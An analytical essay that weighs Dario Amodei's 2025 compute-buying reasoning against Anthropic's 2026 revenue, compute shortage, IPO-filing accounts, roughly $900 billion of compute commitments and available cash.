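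Several estimates support the price Amodei gave Patel, $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost to an owner at about $8.5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or $13 billion if the equipment lasts only three years. Dylan Patel gives the same range as Amodei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC that each gigawatt costs roughly $50 billion to $60 billion in total. However, Sources reported from the DealBook Summit that a gigawatt data center costs roughly $10 billion to build "over five years". That would be $2 billion a year, at most a fifth of what Amodei told Patel.

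The newsletter probably conflated two figures. Lyall's *The AI reckoning*, another account of the DealBook interview, puts the cost of a gigawatt at roughly $50 billion and reports that Amodei described a chipmaker investing $10 billion to cover the first year. Spread over five years, $50 billion is $10 billion a year, the low end of Amodei's February range.

Patel pointed out that Amodei's projection was for the whole industry, and Amodei agreed. It shows that AI companies and their suppliers are together building roughly what his forecast would justify, but not how much of this Anthropic is doing. Patel estimated that if Anthropic's compute tripled every year, it would have 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, at a cost of about $100 billion a year. Amodei said these numbers were too small but would not give the real ones. Ten gigawatts is only a tenth of what he expected the industry to add in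 2028 alone. Without knowing how far Patel's numbers fell short, nobody outside the company could tell whether its orders fitted a forecast of three years or one of ten.

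## What happened to Anthropic's revenue and compute in 2026

Eight months later, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed much of what Amodei had withheld from Patel. By then it had badly underestimated demand, though Amodei had warned about the risk of overestimating it.

At the company's developer conference in May, Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold in the first quarter on an annualized basis. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remark, but its title gives the annualized rate as the growth in one quarter. Revenue had roughly tripled in the quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year would produce 81-fold growth. Tenfold annual growth is about 78% a quarter, so by the end of March demand was nearly 70% above the plan.

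Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at $30 billion between those dates. Revenue therefore passed the $20 billion low end of Amodei's December range within months and had almost reached the $50 billion high end by May.

A cautious plan ought to be too low most of the time, so passing $20 billion is no great embarrassment. Reaching the top of the range seven months early is worse, because it means the range itself was too narrow. But an error of that size also supports his claim that nobody can forecast demand well enough to order compute two years ahead. (It is not obvious how the company could have planned for tenfold growth when Amodei had called it "really dumb" to assume it would continue. Perhaps it prepared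 its products for that much and ordered compute for less.)

### The shortage

By the start of April, Anthropic was capping usage at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Claude Code users complained about the limits and about worse performance, and some said they were canceling. The compute shortage was only partly to blame. Anthropic later admitted that three bugs had affected the product starting in early March.

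Axios reported that Dylan Patel, who in March blamed Amodei's caution for the shortage, also warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI was securing the best supply. Amodei had accepted the risk of a shortage in advance, so the dispute is about how much it hurt Anthropic. At the DealBook Summit he said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors, and Axios described him as preferring to lose some customers for a while rather than buy too much.

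Anthropic's most urgent remedy was to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, in May. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, a rival, had built the data center, and SpaceX now owned it. Musk had previously called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". The deal gave Anthropic 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity within a month. Anthropic promptly doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and stopped reducing limits for individual accounts at peak hours.

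SpaceX's share-sale filing, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the price of the deal at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower rate in May and June, for capacity at Colossus and a second site, Colossus II. That is $15 billion a year, or up to about $45 billion in all. An analyst gave Fortune a much lower estimate, saying the deal might bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year, which for 300 megawatts would be within the price range Amodei gave Dwarkesh Patel.

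Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. If demand had collapsed, Anthropic could have left after paying about $3.75 billion. The right to cancel protects Anthropic against weak demand, but it's hard to see anyone building a trillion dollars' worth of data centers for a customer who could leave in three months. SpaceX can also cancel, and it needs compute to train its own models. The two companies kept signing deals anyway, and by October these gave Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

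### The price of buying late

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. As Rijo reported, it blamed the loss primarily on two things. It had spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute contracts, whose prices were well above those of its multi-year deals, and it had taken $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges it would have made about $1.4 billion. The expensive compute was therefore a heavy cost, but it did not cause the loss by itself. (The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had risen in value.)

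Anthropic did not say how much more the short-term compute cost. Buying late added about $1.7 billion to the quarter's costs if the short-term price was 50% above the long-term price, and about $2.5 billion if it was double. Either amount would be between 10% and 15% of revenue. In Amodei's trillion-dollar example, a buyer whose revenue grew only fivefold a year would lose three times its revenue. On this comparison, he was right that buying too little compute costs less than buying too much.

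The comparison leaves out the customers who went elsewhere and the research that did not happen. Revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced the increase by about $600 million, but without them growth would still have been only about 52%. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had done poorly against OpenAI that quarter because users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned seasonal effects and customers' concerns about how Anthropic keeps their data. It is plausible that a lack of compute in the spring led to weaker models in the summer, in which case caution did more harm than the accounts show, but nothing Anthropic has published would confirm this.

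### Revenue against the two growth paths

The table compares the first three quarters with the fivefold and tenfold paths from Amodei's example. Both paths start from $9 billion at the beginning of the year, and the figures are for the middle of each quarter. The first-quarter results are the first-half results minus the second-quarter results.

| 2026 | Revenue | Annualized | 5x a year | 10x a year | Operating result |
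|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $11 billion | $12 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | $16 billion | $21 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | $25 billion | $38 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Revenue was above both paths all year. The paths end the year at $45 billion and $90 billion. The third-quarter figure is between those levels, and Anthropic would reach $90 billion if revenue grew by about 21% a quarter from there.

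Growth of 47% a quarter comes to about 4.6-fold a year, slightly less than on the slower path. If it continued, annualized revenue would be about $560 billion at the end of 2027. That is far more than the $4.6 billion Anthropic earned in 2025, but $440 billion short of a trillion-dollar yearly bill. To reach $1 trillion by then, revenue would have to grow by about 63% every quarter. The current growth rate suggests Anthropic could afford the $300 billion order, which Amodei had treated as the cautious alternative. It does not strengthen the case for the trillion-dollar order, even though Anthropic underestimated demand more in 2026 than in any other year.

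The second-quarter profit is what Amodei's toy model predicts for a company that has underestimated demand. The third-quarter loss does not fit the model, because in it only too little demand causes a loss. Anthropic was paying extra to correct a compute shortage, which the model cannot represent because all its compute has the same price.

### Research during the shortage

Amodei had described training as getting whatever compute customers don't use, but the accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that research had a more secure share of compute than that.

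Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion can't all be compute, because Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for those six months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries. Counting all of it as compute would put research's share at 80%, far above the 50% in the toy model.

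A safer estimate is that research took less than 73% of total compute spending, though very likely more than half. This assumes the $2.4 billion was all compute, which leaves about $6.5 billion, or 73%, for uses other than serving paying customers. Research probably took most of that, but Anthropic's staff also use Claude heavily, and free users need compute too.

This is odd for a company that was rationing its product. The same hardware can do both jobs, so Anthropic could have moved more of it to customers. It scheduled training around peak hours to free some capacity, but kept a great deal of compute for other work while customers were complaining. A company would behave this way if its chief executive thought the next models mattered more than the current quarter's sales. In its November update, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold of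 "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

The same accounts weaken his case for small orders. In the toy model, each dollar spent on inference brings in $3. In the first half of 2026, it brought in nearly $7. If extra compute would have earned as much, the best order under the toy model's retailer's rule would cover about the 85th percentile of demand instead of the 67th. The risk of bankruptcy is still a reason to order less, but at these margins Anthropic lost more money on each customer it turned away than Amodei's round numbers implied.

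### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic left the total of its commitments blank when it filed on 26 October, so reporters added up different parts. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with chip leases included. Forlini got $542 billion to $567 billion by adding $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 to $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion.

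A week later Anthropic put its own commitments at $895.4 billion. This figure covers purchases and leases, including leases that have not begun and contracts signed after September. It probably differs from the earlier totals mostly because of how commitments were counted, since the commitment to Google, one of the largest, had risen by less than $7 billion. On 10 November the company raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Contracts without a fixed price could add another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

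The order in Amodei's example came to $5 trillion over five years. Anthropic has committed to spend less than a fifth of that and has until 2045 to pay. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Payments from October 2027 to the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, a little more than the $100 billion that Dwarkesh Patel had guessed for 2027 or 2028 and that Amodei had called too small.

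At the toy model's ratio, $117 billion of compute supports about $175 billion of revenue, roughly two and a half times the third-quarter level. A buyer who expected ten years without major change probably wouldn't commit to that much compute, while one who was sure of trillions in revenue by 2030 would want far more. But compute takes one to two years to arrive, so Anthropic doesn't need to order the larger amount until 2028.

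Some of the commitments are also less binding than the total suggests. About $213.8 billion is in arrangements that carry termination rights or begin only if certain conditions are met. Sean (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Anthropic can therefore pay later if a data center is late, but not if customer demand is.

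### Customers who can leave and cash in the bank

About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, just over 1% of what it has committed to pay suppliers. It has been offering large customers lower prices in return for multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

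So far customers have spent more instead of leaving. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But Anthropic needs more growth to meet its commitments, because the $70.7 billion due over the next twelve months is slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay what it owes. It also warned that it could not assure them revenue would keep growing, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

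Amodei's example left out money from investors. Mowshowitz noted that by October Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Including short-term investments and an unused credit line, it had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, enough to pay the next year's compute bill twice. In mid-November it offered 825 million shares at up to $78 each, with trading expected to start on 19 November, and planned to sell another $26 billion of stock privately. Selling everything at the top price would raise about $90 billion more.

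As a rough estimate, if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion, which is $163 billion less than its commitments for those years. It could cover that gap with its available money and the share sale, which total about $237 billion, leaving $74 billion for salaries and other non-compute costs. Those costs were about $5 billion in the second quarter, and at that rate they would total $85 billion by the end of 2030. The company would be nearly out of money by then, but it might survive because it pays part of those costs in stock. If revenue fell by half, the gap would be about $307 billion and the money would run out.

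Equity is therefore a much bigger hedge than Amodei's reply allowed for. It would not save the buyer in his example, who would lose $200 billion a year if revenue stalled at $800 billion and would use up $237 billion in about fourteen months. It also works only if the company raises the money beforehand, because investors who buy shares while revenue is growing by nearly half every quarter may not buy them after two bad years.

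Money from suppliers has the same weakness. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of chip rent at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, and that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Google could therefore withhold money just when weak sales made Anthropic need it. Epoch AI explained that Broadcom and Google have also agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses on some data centers if Anthropic stops paying. That makes the borrowing cheaper, but it would not save Anthropic from bankruptcy.
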